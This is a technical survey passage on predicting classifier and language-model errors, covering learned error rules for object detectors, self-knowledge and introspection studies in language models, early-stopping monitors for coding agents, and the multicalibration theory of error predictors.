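The method measures the distance from a new box's features to each of the 12. A random forest turns these distances into a probability that the label is wrong. Each detector has a separate forest for each class, 24 in all. Each forest is trained on its detector's own training images, where a detection counts as an error if it doesn't sufficiently overlap a true object of the same class.

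The rule learner then receives conditions of the form "the error probability is at least τ" for a range of thresholds, and produces rules such as

error(*i*, *c*, *x*) ← (detector *i* labels *x* as *c*) ∧ (error probability of *x* ≥ τ).

This still has the form of an error detection rule, but the learner only has to choose one threshold for each detector and class, within the limit on lost recall. Combining conditions adds nothing, because "at least 0.9 or at least 0.7" is the same as "at least 0.7". The forest drone's alarm threshold was the same kind of rule.

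### What a person can still read

A person can still see which detector the system rejected, for which class, and how far the error probability exceeded the threshold. The part that combines the detectors is also as readable as before. It uses the principle that an object has only one class, and its output lists the detectors and classes that the system accepted. If two detectors label an object differently, the system can show both labels.

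The rules no longer explain why a particular box is suspect. Someone can check "this pedestrian overlaps a vehicle" against the picture, but not "error probability 0.83". A developer could display the training pictures nearest to each prototype, which might show that a supposed pedestrian looks more like a typical vehicle. But the forest combines 12 distances through many decision trees, so the nearest prototype isn't necessarily why it gave a high score. The objection that Xi and colleagues raised against black-box error predictors now applies to these rules too.

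In return, nobody has to think of the conditions or gather maps and typical sizes for a new place. Leiva and colleagues add that hand-written conditions are the same for every detector and so can't capture where each one is unreliable. That is only partly true, since the learner chose conditions separately for each detector. But a forest trained on one detector's features can pick up weaknesses that no one has thought to describe. It needs access to those features, whereas many hand-written checks need only the picture and the boxes.

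### A score that hardly depends on the rules

The follow-up compared the same consistency method with both kinds of condition. The largest difference in F1 was 0.0018. On the light mixture, for example, the exact method scored 0.7538 with the learned score and 0.7534 with hand-written conditions. The average results over all 15 test sets, using the learned score, were:

| Method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
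| Average single detector | 0.48 |
| Best single detector | 0.55 |
| Vote in which "no detection" counts as a vote | 0.46 |
| Plurality vote among the detectors that found the object | 0.64 |
| Exact consistency method | 0.63 |
| Greedy consistency method | 0.64 |

Plurality voting, which picks the most common label, matched the consistency method without using any error rules, so much of the method's apparent advantage over voting disappeared. The stricter vote did badly because it discards objects that only one or two detectors can see, and such objects must be common in heavy weather. A similarly strict vote may also explain the poor baseline in the earlier paper.

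The greedy method took between 2 and 20 seconds per test set. The exact method took about five minutes and gave no added benefit on these images.

The match in F1 between the learned and hand-written conditions is weaker evidence than it seems. On the light mixture, with the limit on lost recall at 0.5, the two had 405 flagged detections in common. The learned score alone flagged another 3,347 and the hand-written conditions alone another 4,921, so the overlap was 4.7% of all flagged detections. If two nearly separate sets of flags lead to the same F1, the final score can't depend much on which detections the rules flag.

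Leiva and colleagues also combined the two kinds of rule in two ways, one discarding a detection only if both flagged it and the other if either did. The two kinds flag so few of the same detections that requiring both is close to using no error rules, which makes it a rough baseline. In the worst weather, the two combinations scored 0.329 and 0.330, against 0.342 for the learned score alone and 0.344 for the hand-written conditions. On that test set, either kind of rule therefore seems to add little more than 0.01 to F1.

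This is partly because all these methods can only select from labels the detectors have already produced. The researchers calculated the best F1 any such selection could reach, and both plurality voting and their own methods came close to it. Most of the remaining loss comes from objects that no detector found or that none labelled correctly.

### How many errors the learned score finds

The error predictor's own results test the forests more directly. Averaged over detectors, classes and test sets, error precision was 0.74, error recall 0.19 and error F1 0.31. At those rates, for every 100 wrong detections it would catch 19 and raise about 7 false alarms. It did best on the detector trained without weather effects, with a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.25, and worst on the snow detector, with a precision of 0.61 and a recall of 0.13.

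Recall may have been low because the forests learned from the detectors' own training images and so had too few mistakes to learn from, as ConfidNet did. The change of weather may also have moved the features away from the patterns the forests had learned. The robot-arm probes similarly lost accuracy on unseen tasks. Testing the forests on new images from each detector's own weather would help separate these explanations.

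### Ghost boxes and the use of true labels

The training and test errors also differ. The forests' training errors include wrong labels and "ghosts", boxes that match no real object. Before combining the detectors, Leiva and colleagues used the ground truth, the true positions of all the objects, to remove every ghost from the test data, so the only errors left were wrong labels on real objects. If the error predictor was scored on the same filtered data, some of what the forests had learned was no longer useful.

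Removing the ghosts makes the task much easier, because the consistency method cannot reject them and only error rules can. The method treats a box that matches no real object as a separate object, so the box contradicts nothing, and keeping it increases the number of labels. By removing ghosts, the follow-up may also have removed the mistakes that its rules catch best. Most of the thousands of false boxes that rules removed for the detector trained without weather effects were probably ghosts, such as leaves or snowflakes labelled as pedestrians.

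Leiva and colleagues also used the objects' true positions (the ground truth) to match boxes from different detectors that belonged to the same object. A drone over an unfamiliar city would have to match the boxes by comparing them with each other, and would sometimes get it wrong. The researchers list finding ghosts without the ground truth as future work, so the reported F1 scores are higher than the same detectors would achieve in use.

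The exact method showed its clearest advantage over plurality voting in a simulated attack in which three of the six detectors gave the same wrong label to about 90% of objects. It averaged an F1 of 0.42, compared with 0.35 for voting.

A smaller test used real photographs and counted ghosts as errors. It combined two detectors, one trained on colour pictures and the other on infrared pictures of the same streets. The consistency method and plurality voting both scored 0.672, slightly below the infrared detector alone at 0.680. The two detectors almost never gave the same object different labels, so the consistency method had hardly any contradictions to resolve.

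## Predicting whether a language model will answer correctly

The object detectors in the simulated city chose among four labels, but a language model writes out its answer. It has no short list of classes to assign probabilities to, and someone has to judge whether the text is right. The method is otherwise the same. Researchers collect a model's answers, mark them, and train an error predictor on the marks. The base model here is the language model whose mistakes the researchers want to predict.

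Most tests have found that a language model can't predict its own errors better than another model that has the same record of the first model's past answers, apart from a small advantage on factual questions.

### Marking written answers

A program can mark short factual answers right or wrong by comparing them with the known answer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, did this for trivia questions. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, let their models write whole paragraphs, and a second language model that could see the true answer marked each one right or wrong. Software is usually judged by whether it passes a set of tests.

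A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so it can answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next. Kadavath and colleagues therefore sampled 30 of the model's answers to each question. If 20 were right, the training target for that question was in effect 2/3. A high share of right answers doesn't always reflect knowledge. For example, if a question asks for any composite number up to 100, a model that names numbers in that range at random will be right about three times in four.

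### Asking the model, probing it, or watching from outside

The most direct way to predict a language model's errors is to ask the model, or train it, to give the probability that its answer is right. Researchers can also train a probe on the model's activations, like the failure probes for robot arms, or use a separate model that reads only text, such as the question, the answer or a transcript of the work so far. A separate model suits commercial systems whose owners keep the activations private.

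Kadavath and colleagues, at Anthropic, worked mainly with the first approach. In one method, they showed a model one of its own answers, asked whether it was true, and measured the probability the model gave to "true". For short answers, this worked better when the prompt also contained several other answers the model had given to the same question. Smaller models' answers were easier for models of all sizes to judge.

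Their other method predicts from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly. They added an extra output to the model and trained the whole network on whether its answers were marked correct. The table gives the AUROC for their largest model, which has 52 billion parameters. They trained neither version on the school mathematics problems.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and code |
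|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

A predictor trained only on trivia had some ability to rank the other questions by how likely the model was to answer them correctly, but its probabilities were often far off. On story completion, it gave low probabilities for nearly every question.

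A predictor that sees only the question may learn which questions are hard in general rather than which ones this model can answer. Kadavath and colleagues tested for this by comparing two models of about equal ability trained on different text. Each model predicted its own successes somewhat better than it predicted the other's.

### One predictor for eight models

Xiao and colleagues trained a single error predictor on eight language models' answers to questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. They started from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Each training example contained the name of the model that answered, the question, the answer, and "yes" or "no" for whether the answer was right. The predictor's score for a new answer is the probability it assigns to "yes".

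The table compares the shared predictor's AUROC with that of predictors each trained on one base model's answers. All of the predictors started from Qwen3-8B. The shared predictor's training data included no answers from the last two base models.

| Base model | Predictor for this model only | Shared predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.857 | 0.890 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.811 | 0.865 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.835 | 0.867 |
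| Phi-3-mini | 0.853 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.876 | 0.877 |

The shared predictor's advantage may come partly from having more training data. The team matched its training to that of eight single-model predictors combined, so it had about eight times as many examples as any one of them.

Without extra training, the base models varied widely in how well they judged their own answers. Llama3-70B scored 0.584, compared with 0.849 for the shared predictor. Qwen3-32B, a newer reasoning model, scored 0.861, so the shared predictor's 0.877 was a small improvement.

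When its input was cut down to the question alone, the predictor still did better than guessing. Adding the letter that the base model had chosen raised accuracy by another 7 percentage points, and adding the full text of the answer helped further, so the wording of an answer also helps predict errors. The letter probably helps because the predictor can work out its own answer and compare the two. Much of its skill would then come from the same kind of evidence that the image rules used, which was disagreement between networks.

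The shared predictor was not trained on trivia questions, but its AUROC on them matched that of a predictor that was (0.896 and 0.895). Its probabilities were much less accurate, with an average calibration error of 0.105 compared with 0.023. Adjusting them with 5% of the trivia data cut the error to 0.031.

### Does a model have inside knowledge of its errors?

In research on language models, unlike in robotics, introspection means a model's access to information about itself that outsiders lack. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) turns this into a test in which a model must report on its own state better than another model that has the same prompt and output.

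Xiao and colleagues ran such a test on errors. They trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict both their own success and each other's, with these AUROCs:

| Predictor | Qwen's success, question only | Llama's success, question only | Qwen's success, answer shown | Llama's success, answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.753 | 0.838 | 0.875 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.732 | 0.747 | 0.784 | 0.788 |

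Qwen did better in every column, even on Llama's own answers. Qwen also gets more of the exam questions right, so Xiao and colleagues conclude that a stronger predictor matters more than self-knowledge.

The figures also give weak evidence of self-knowledge. If Qwen were simply the better predictor, its lead should be the same whichever model it was predicting. Given only the question, it led by 0.031 when predicting its own success and by 0.006 when predicting Llama's, a difference of 0.025. Two pairs of smaller models show differences in the same direction, of 0.010 and 0.018, but all three differences are small enough to be due to chance.

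With the answer shown, the pattern reverses. Qwen's lead was 0.054 on its own answers and 0.087 on Llama's, and a smaller Qwen–Llama pair shows a similar reversal. This makes sense, because a model that answered wrongly for lack of knowledge still lacks that knowledge when it checks the answer, while another model has different gaps.

The best evidence that a model knows things about itself that another model doesn't comes from predicting behaviour rather than errors. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models questions such as what the second character of their output would be, or whether they would answer with an even number. They trained Llama 70B on facts about its own behaviour and GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama. On new tasks, Llama predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama with 31.8%. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o predicted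 itself with 49.4% accuracy and Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6%. Training on more examples didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35%.

Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour with further training that included no questions about the model itself. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. They suggest that the model internally computes what it would write, then identifies the property it was asked about. That would also explain why the models failed to predict properties of long outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write.

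A model's advantage in predicting its own behavior may not extend to predicting its errors, because whether an answer is right depends on the world as well as on the answer, unlike a property such as the answer's second character. The advantage disappeared on the more practical question of whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would sway the model. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%.

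*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) adds that models differ in training data and in what they learn easily, which could produce a self-prediction advantage without introspection. Two later tests of models' knowledge of their own behaviour found no such advantage. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B learned to judge claims about their own behaviour, but each did no better than the other model did when trained on the same claims. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models read a record of their own past behaviour and predicted what they would do next. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.19 with their actual behaviour, compared with 0.28 for Claude Sonnet 4's predictions from the same records.

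### Questions on which models disagree

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary tests can hide a model's inside knowledge of its own errors, because language models tend to fail on the same questions. On average, two of the study's three models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions. A probe on one model's activations can therefore predict another model's errors by detecting when the first model will fail.

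They trained probes on the activations each model produced while reading a question, to predict whether that model or a different one would answer correctly. Across all questions, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. The team then scored the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations did better for all three models on all three datasets. They didn't do better on mathematics, perhaps because the difficulty of a calculation depends more on the problem than on what a particular model has memorised.

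A model's own activations give a real but tiny advantage on factual questions. In a comparison that added a fourth, larger model, the three original models' own activations raised the AUROC by 0.015 to 0.034, averaged over layers. The larger model's own activations gave similar gains on two of the factual datasets and none on the third. The paper also gives each gain as a share of the distance to a perfect score, which implies that the original models' own probes scored only about 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions, barely better than guessing.

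The test also puts the outside probes at a disadvantage, because on these questions one model succeeds exactly when the other fails. If an outside probe has learned to detect when its own model will succeed, it will predict wrongly here. The result still means that activations contain information specific to one model, but it exaggerates the practical benefit of reading them.

A probe may also look good only because it is compared with a weak text classifier. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe on the activations from the first 48 tokens (words or parts of words) predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, while a simple classifier based on the words in the same text reached 0.641. Stronger text classifiers, such as a fine-tuned language model, narrowed the gap, and the probe did not beat all of them. The sample included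 only 45 wrong answers.

*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) measured how much activations add to signals from a model's output. On multiple-choice questions, adding activations raised the AUROC by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a task that depended on whether an identifier existed in a database, the gains were 0.002 and 0.004, respectively. The identifier alone already gave an AUROC of 0.98 for Qwen, so little improvement was possible.

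### What a model learns about itself in training

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, studied what language models learn from training on their own successes and failures. Each of ten open models learned to estimate its accuracy on individual multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. Accuracy here means the probability the model gives to the correct option. The test questions came from different topics than the training questions.

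Before training, the confidence that the models stated in words correlated with their accuracy at only 0.04. After training, the correlation was 0.73. The figures aren't fully comparable, because the trained estimates came from a probe instead of written text.

The trained estimates often followed something other than accuracy. Yax and colleagues define a model's output consistency as

1 − *H* / log *M*,

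where *M* is the number of options and *H* is the entropy of the probabilities the model gives them. Consistency is 1 if the model always picks the same option and 0 if it picks at random. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. Its consistency is 0.88. If the favoured option is right, its accuracy is 0.97, but if it is wrong, its accuracy is only 0.01.

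On medical questions, the estimates of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy, compared with 0.84 and 0.99 on arithmetic. The difference seems to depend on how close the test questions are to the training questions, since the arithmetic topics were all similar. The estimates of models trained on arithmetic switched to following consistency on science and medical questions.

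On topics far from those it was trained on, such a predictor therefore rates the mistakes that the model makes consistently as likely successes. Consistency is also close to ordinary classifier confidence, and anyone with access to the option probabilities can calculate it without training a predictor.

Yax and colleagues describe consistency as first-person knowledge and a record of success by topic as third-person knowledge, which an outside observer could also learn. On this view, a model has some inside information, mainly about how settled its answer is. They didn't test whether another model could predict consistency equally well.

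### Stopping an agent that is going to fail

An agent is a language model that works in steps, issuing commands and reading the results. A long run can cost a lot before anyone finds out it has failed. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small monitors to stop failing runs early. The agents' task was to repair software, and a run succeeded if the software passed a set of tests.

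Every step in a run gets the run's final result as its label, so all the steps of a failed run count as signs of failure, even those at which the agent could still have recovered. The monitor's input is the step number and the last three actions with their results. The main version averages the scores of five copies of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on 4,867 tasks, all carried out by GPT models.

The monitor first checks a run after five steps. At that point, the trained monitor's AUROC for runs by GPT-5.6 Luna was 0.642 on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of repair tasks, and 0.645 on part of the harder SWE-bench Pro. Without training, the same monitor scored 0.494 and 0.450, so training improved its predictions from roughly chance to weakly informative.

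Later checks follow every three steps, and the monitor stops the run if the score passes a threshold. Liang and colleagues set the threshold so that at most 5% of successful runs in a separate sample would stop. They compared the monitor with large language models that judged the same excerpts. In the table, the counts of stopped runs follow from the paper's percentages, and cost includes the monitoring:

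| Tasks and agent | Failing runs stopped | Successful runs stopped | Change in cost per solved task | Same, best large judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | 6 of 119 | 3 of 306 | −4.5% | +8.4% |
| Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 99 | 0 of 326 | +0.2% | +10.3% |
| Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | 30 of 69 | 40 of 144 | −24.2% | 0.0% |
| Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 of 106 | 9 of 107 | −30.6% | −29.0% |

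On Pro with GPT-5.6 Luna, more than half of the runs that the monitor stopped would have succeeded. With the monitor, the agent solved 104 tasks instead of 144, at a little over half the cost. The saving is worthwhile for someone who can always spend it on other tasks, but not for someone who needs these particular tasks done.

The threshold transferred poorly, as it did with the robot-arm probes. The monitor stopped 1% of GPT-5.6 Luna's successful runs on Verified and 28% on Pro, although it ranked runs about equally well on both. One likely reason is that runs on Pro are longer, so each has more chances to cross the threshold. The monitor never stopped a Claude Sonnet 4.6 run on Verified.

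Monitoring lowers the cost per solved task only if *g* > *m* + *r*, where *g* is the share of the running cost that early stops avoid, *m* is the cost of monitoring as a share of the original running cost, and *r* is the share of successful runs lost. This is because monitoring multiplies the cost per solved task by (1 − *g* + *m*)/(1 − *r*). Claude Opus 5 ranked failures better than any other judge or monitor in the study. As a judge of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Verified, it avoided 16.0% of the running cost, but its checks added 44.9%, so the cost per solved task rose by 34.7%.

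### Readable checks on equations

The trained predictors for language models output a score without a reason. EDCIM, the method in *Error Detection and Correction for Interpretable Mathematics in Large Language Models*, is the most similar to the readable rules for GPS tracks and images. A small local model, Phi-3 Mini, writes the equations for each problem, and an ordinary algebra program solves them. A larger model rewrites any equations that a rule flags.

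There are no classes here, so the rules use a single list of conditions for every answer. Each condition is a range, such as "the number of equations is 8 or 9". Other conditions use the number of additions or multiplications, or how much ten answers to the same problem differ. The learner picks the useful ranges using a tenth of the data, which is about 100 problems for DRAW-1K, a set of 1,000 algebra problems. It keeps false alarms on those problems below a limit, here 10%.

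The table gives the share of problems solved and the share that went to the larger model, DeepSeek. CRITIC is an earlier method that sends every answer back for correction.

| Method | DRAW-1K: solved | Sent on | GSM8K: solved | Sent on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3, one answer | 75.2% | 0% | 52.2% | 0% |
| Phi-3, most common solvable answer of ten | 81.9% | 0% | 61.7% | 0% |
| Phi-3, with DeepSeek correcting flagged answers (EDCIM) | 87.8% | 36% | 75.0% | 43% |
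| Phi-3, with DeepSeek correcting every answer (CRITIC) | 92.7% | 100% | 84.6% | 100% |

The rules avoided more than half of the calls to DeepSeek but lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points. To see how much the choice of problems mattered, we can compare the rules with a system that takes the most common solvable answer from Phi-3 and sends problems on at random. If CRITIC's accuracy applied to the problems it sent, this system would solve about 85.8% of DRAW-1K (0.64 × 81.9 + 0.36 × 92.7) and 71.5% of GSM8K. The rules did only about 2 and 3.5 points better, respectively.

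The error precision of 0.488 that Shakarian reported is probably for DRAW-1K, since the accuracy reported with it nearly matches the accuracy on that dataset. If so, the rules caught about 70% of Phi-3's errors but raised false alarms on about 18% of the problems, nearly twice the limit. Exceeding the limit isn't surprising for rules learned from so few examples.

False alarms did little harm because the larger model rarely changed a right answer to a wrong one. Even when its correction was wrong, the new equations were usually closer to the true ones. Prompts that named the triggered conditions worked better than a fixed prompt. When Phi-3 corrected its own flagged answers, it solved 66.2% of GSM8K and 78.8% of DRAW-1K, compared with 61.7% and 81.9% when it took its most common solvable answer.

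Anyone can check these conditions, but they explain less than "the coarse label is tank, but the fine label is BMP-1". A large number of equations suggests a hard problem but doesn't show which equation is wrong. The conditions that compare ten answers are a readable test of output consistency, and like other such tests, they miss the error if Phi-3 writes the same wrong equations ten times.

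## When a second predictor can know more than the classifier

Zhang and colleagues, who built ALERT, had to answer the objection that designers could instead use predictable mistakes to improve the base system. This objection is largely right for two classes but fails for more, because the best available answer can still be more likely wrong than right. But a good classifier's confidence is already low then, so a second predictor adds nothing. The second predictor helps only if the classifier's confidence is wrong in a way that a model can learn to detect, or if the second predictor has evidence that the classifier lacks.

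### Flipping answers when there are two classes

Suppose an error predictor flags a share *s* of all inputs, and a yes-or-no classifier is wrong on a share *q* of those. Swapping "yes" and "no" on the flagged inputs makes the wrong answers right and the right ones wrong. Accuracy changes by

*s* × (*q* − (1 − *q*)) = *s*(2*q* − 1),

which is positive whenever *q* is above one half. So if no such swap can improve a two-class classifier, the error predictor can't pick out any group of inputs on which the classifier is wrong more often than right.

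In the running example, 120 of the 150 flagged answers are wrong. If there were only two classes, flipping all 150 would raise accuracy from 0.80 to 0.89. Withholding them would give an accuracy of 0.906 on the remaining inputs but leave 150 inputs without an answer.

The argument doesn't cover answers that are unreliable but still more likely right than wrong. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that ALERT could flag these answers. If a classifier is wrong on 40% of one group of patients and 5% of another, flipping its answers for the first group would lower accuracy, but a doctor would still want the warning.

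### Five classes and no better answer

As with the mixed group of bus, car and train trips, the best answer can still be more likely wrong than right. Suppose that, given everything in an input, the true probabilities of five classes are 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. The best answer is wrong 70% of the time, and any other answer would be wrong more often. With *K* classes, the best answer can have up to a 1 − 1/*K* chance of being wrong, which is 0.50 for two classes and 0.80 for five.

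But a classifier with a confidence of 0.30 on this input already gives the same warning. If its probabilities are always this accurate, the best policy is a simple threshold known as Chow's rule, after C.-K. Chow, whose 1957 paper on character recognition Rabanser and Papernot cite for the idea of abstaining. Let a wrong answer cost 1, a right answer 0 and a refusal *c*. An answer with probability *p* of being right costs 1 − *p* on average, so the system should answer only if

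*p* > 1 − *c*.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example where the penalty for refusing, *c*, is 0.2, so the system answers only when its probability of being correct is above 0.8. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. In the five-class example, the system should refuse unless the penalty for refusing is more than 0.7. The one-third threshold in ALERT's points system follows the same rule with *c* = 2/3.

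Chow's rule is optimal only when the true probabilities are known, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that in practice they never are. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Fumera and colleagues found that the rule does badly when the estimated probabilities are far off, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. These thresholds are already a very simple error predictor, because they can account for differences between classes, such as a confidence of 0.8 being less reliable for "bus" than for "train".

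### Confidence that is wrong for one group

Calibration is only an average, so it can hide errors in opposite directions. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) describes a predictor that is calibrated over the general population but not for patients with a certain medical history. In this invented version, a classifier gives each of 1,000 patients a 0.20 probability of having a disease:

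| Patients | Number | Number with the disease | Actual rate | Classifier's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the history | 200 | 80 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Without it | 800 | 120 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The classifier is perfectly calibrated overall, but it is not multicalibrated. Multicalibration requires the probabilities to be right on average within every group in some chosen collection, as well as overall. To measure how far a classifier falls short, let *y* be 1 if a patient has the disease and 0 if not, and let *p*(*x*) be the classifier's probability. Each group has a weight function *w*(*x*) between −1 and 1. The multicalibration error is the largest value, over all the weight functions in the collection, of

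| E[(*y* − *p*(*x*)) *w*(*x*)] |,

where E is the average over all patients. If *w* is 1 for patients with the history and 0 for the rest, the value is (80 − 40)/1,000 = 0.04.

This classifier answers "no disease" for everyone with a confidence of 0.80, so its confidence can't rank the answers and has an AUROC of 0.50. An error predictor that sees the medical history can estimate the chance of error as 0.40 for one group and 0.15 for the other, which gives an AUROC of 0.625. Both estimates are below 0.50, so flipping either group's answers would lower accuracy.

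### Why predictable errors imply a multicalibration failure

Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, prove that this connection is general. A second model can improve on a classifier's own estimate of its loss (the penalty for each prediction) if and only if the classifier is not multicalibrated. Their theorem covers many losses for two-class problems and is simplest when the loss is the error label *e*, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

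The classifier's own estimate of its chance of error is *u* = 1 − confidence. The advantage of an error predictor *f* is the amount by which its average squared error is lower:

advantage = E[(*e* − *u*)²] − E[(*e* − *f*)²].

For the patients, *u* is always 0.20 and has an average squared error of 0.160. The predictor that sees the history has an error of 0.150, so its advantage is 0.010.

The main step of the proof is that *e* − *u* equals *y* − *p*, apart from the sign. If the answer is "no disease", then *e* = *y* and *u* = *p*. If it is "disease", then *e* = 1 − *y* and *u* = 1 − *p*. Any pattern in the errors that the confidence misses is therefore also a pattern in the true labels that the probabilities miss. Writing *d* for *f* − *u* and expanding the squares gives

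advantage = 2E[*d*(*e* − *u*)] − E[*d*²] ≤ 2E[*d*(*e* − *u*)].

So if *f* has an advantage of *a*, using *d* as the weight function, with its sign reversed where the answer is "disease", reveals a multicalibration error of at least *a*/2. In the other direction, a multicalibration error of *b* yields an error predictor with an advantage of at least *b*². The full theorem is

½ × largest advantage ≤ multicalibration error ≤ √(largest advantage),

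where the right-hand side also allows error predictors that blend *f* with *u*. For the patients, this gives 0.005 ≤ 0.010 ≤ 0.1. The limits are far apart, and a multicalibration error of 0.01 guarantees an advantage of only 0.0001.

Earlier work on multicalibration showed that designers can also use a weight function like *d* to improve the classifier's probabilities. In the example, they would change 0.20 to 0.40 for patients with the history and to 0.15 for the others. Every answer would still be "no disease", but the classifier's confidence would rank the answers as well as the error predictor did. The objection is therefore partly right, because the designers can use predictable errors to fix the classifier, though the fix may change only its confidence. The same step works with more than two classes if *y* records whether the predicted class is correct and *p* is the classifier's probability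 for that class.

Gollakota and colleagues apply this to networks that have one output for the prediction and another for the expected loss. When training ends, either the second output is hardly better than the network's own estimate, or the network's predictions could still be improved. They prefer the first outcome, although the extra output may have helped during training.

### Tests on customer records and photographs

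Gollakota and colleagues tested the connection on two datasets, one about credit card defaults and one about a bank's marketing calls. They trained six kinds of classifier and four kinds of loss predictor. Each loss predictor used the input and the classifier's probability to predict the loss, which was the squared difference between that probability and the true label. They measured calibration within 13 groups of customers in the first dataset and 15 in the second, based on features such as occupation, education and gender. The multicalibration error was the calibration error of the worst group.

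The loss predictor's advantage was larger when this error was worse. But the clear gains came with naive Bayes, support vector machines and decision trees, which were poorly calibrated overall. With logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, the advantage was negligible even within single groups. Ordinary recalibration, which doesn't use the input again, might therefore have achieved much of the gain.

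The second model can also gain an advantage just by recalibrating the confidence values, which leaves their order unchanged, so even a large advantage doesn't prove that it ranks errors better. Rabanser and Papernot overlook this when they call a large advantage a certificate of poor ranking.

They also claim that at any refusal rate, the accuracy lost through bad ranking is at most √(2 × largest advantage). Their proof leaves out a division by the share of answers the system accepts, and the claim fails when that share is small. Suppose a classifier has a confidence of 0.50 on every input. It is always right on 1% of inputs and right half the time on the rest. No error predictor can have an advantage above 0.0025, so the claimed limit is about 0.07. But a system that accepts only 1% of the answers would be right about half the time with this confidence score and every time with a perfect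 ranking, a loss of about 0.5.

Their experiment is more informative. They trained an image network on 80% of the training images and, after each pass through the data, used the other 20% to train a small error predictor on the network's internal features. On CIFAR-10, the predictor's advantage stayed about the same throughout training. On CIFAR-100 and on photographs of 196 kinds of car, it grew substantially, even after temperature scaling, so general overconfidence probably doesn't fully explain the growth. The advantage hardly grew for an ensemble of five networks. The paper plots only the change since the first pass, so a flat line doesn't mean the predictor had no advantage.

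### Evidence the classifier doesn't have

A network computes its internal features from the input, so they contain no information that isn't in the input, though they can save a small error predictor a lot of computation. Outside evidence can give the predictor information that it could not compute from the input. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a model trained on X-rays from several hospitals. A hospital that uses the model may also have a doctor's observations and the patient's history.

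Running the same classifier on slightly altered copies of an image adds no outside evidence. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, made six mild changes to each image, such as a 2° rotation or a slight blur, and scored each answer by how little the classifier's output changed. They prove that such a score can't predict errors better than the classifier's raw scores if, among images with the same raw scores, the changes affect right and wrong answers in the same way.

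That was nearly true of undamaged images. Among images with a similar gap between the two highest raw scores, the size of the reaction predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.515. Across 16 combinations of network and dataset, the consistency score's AUROC was on average 0.057 lower than that of plain confidence, and the score took about 8 to 15 times as long to compute.

The method did better on CIFAR-10 images with added noise, which made the classifiers badly overconfident. A score based on the blur alone had an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the gap between the top two raw scores. Blurring removes some of the noise, so an answer that changes was probably a response to the noise. But a model that combined consistency with confidence had to learn from the right kind of labelled examples:

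| Labelled images used to train the combination | Gain in AUROC on noisy images |
|---|---|
| Same kind of noise | 0.13 |
| Other damaged images, including other kinds of noise | 0.067 |
| Undamaged images | 0.009 |
| Images with damage other than noise | 0.002 |

The fresh labels were therefore an essential part of the extra evidence. A sensor used only during training, like IVOA's Kinect, can supply such labels. If the sensor stays on the robot after training, its readings can also directly contradict the classifier's output.

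New information can also make an error predictor unnecessary. Kalita and Singh studied networks that sort eye scans into four classes, one of which was drusen (deposits under the retina). Drusen made up 8% of the training scans but a quarter of the test scans, and the networks found only 14% of the drusen cases. Adjusting the raw scores for the known change in class frequencies raised that figure to 53%.

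Internal features seem to help most with errors that the class probabilities don't describe. *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (2026) added an object detector's internal features to an error predictor that otherwise used only the detector's outputs. This improved error detection in 15 of 16 test conditions. The features helped detect boxes drawn around background, duplicate boxes and badly placed boxes in all 16 conditions, but helped detect objects given the wrong class in only two. A likely reason is that the class probabilities already contain most of what the features reveal about the class, as Shin and Kim found for image classifiers.

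### A second model for sleep recordings

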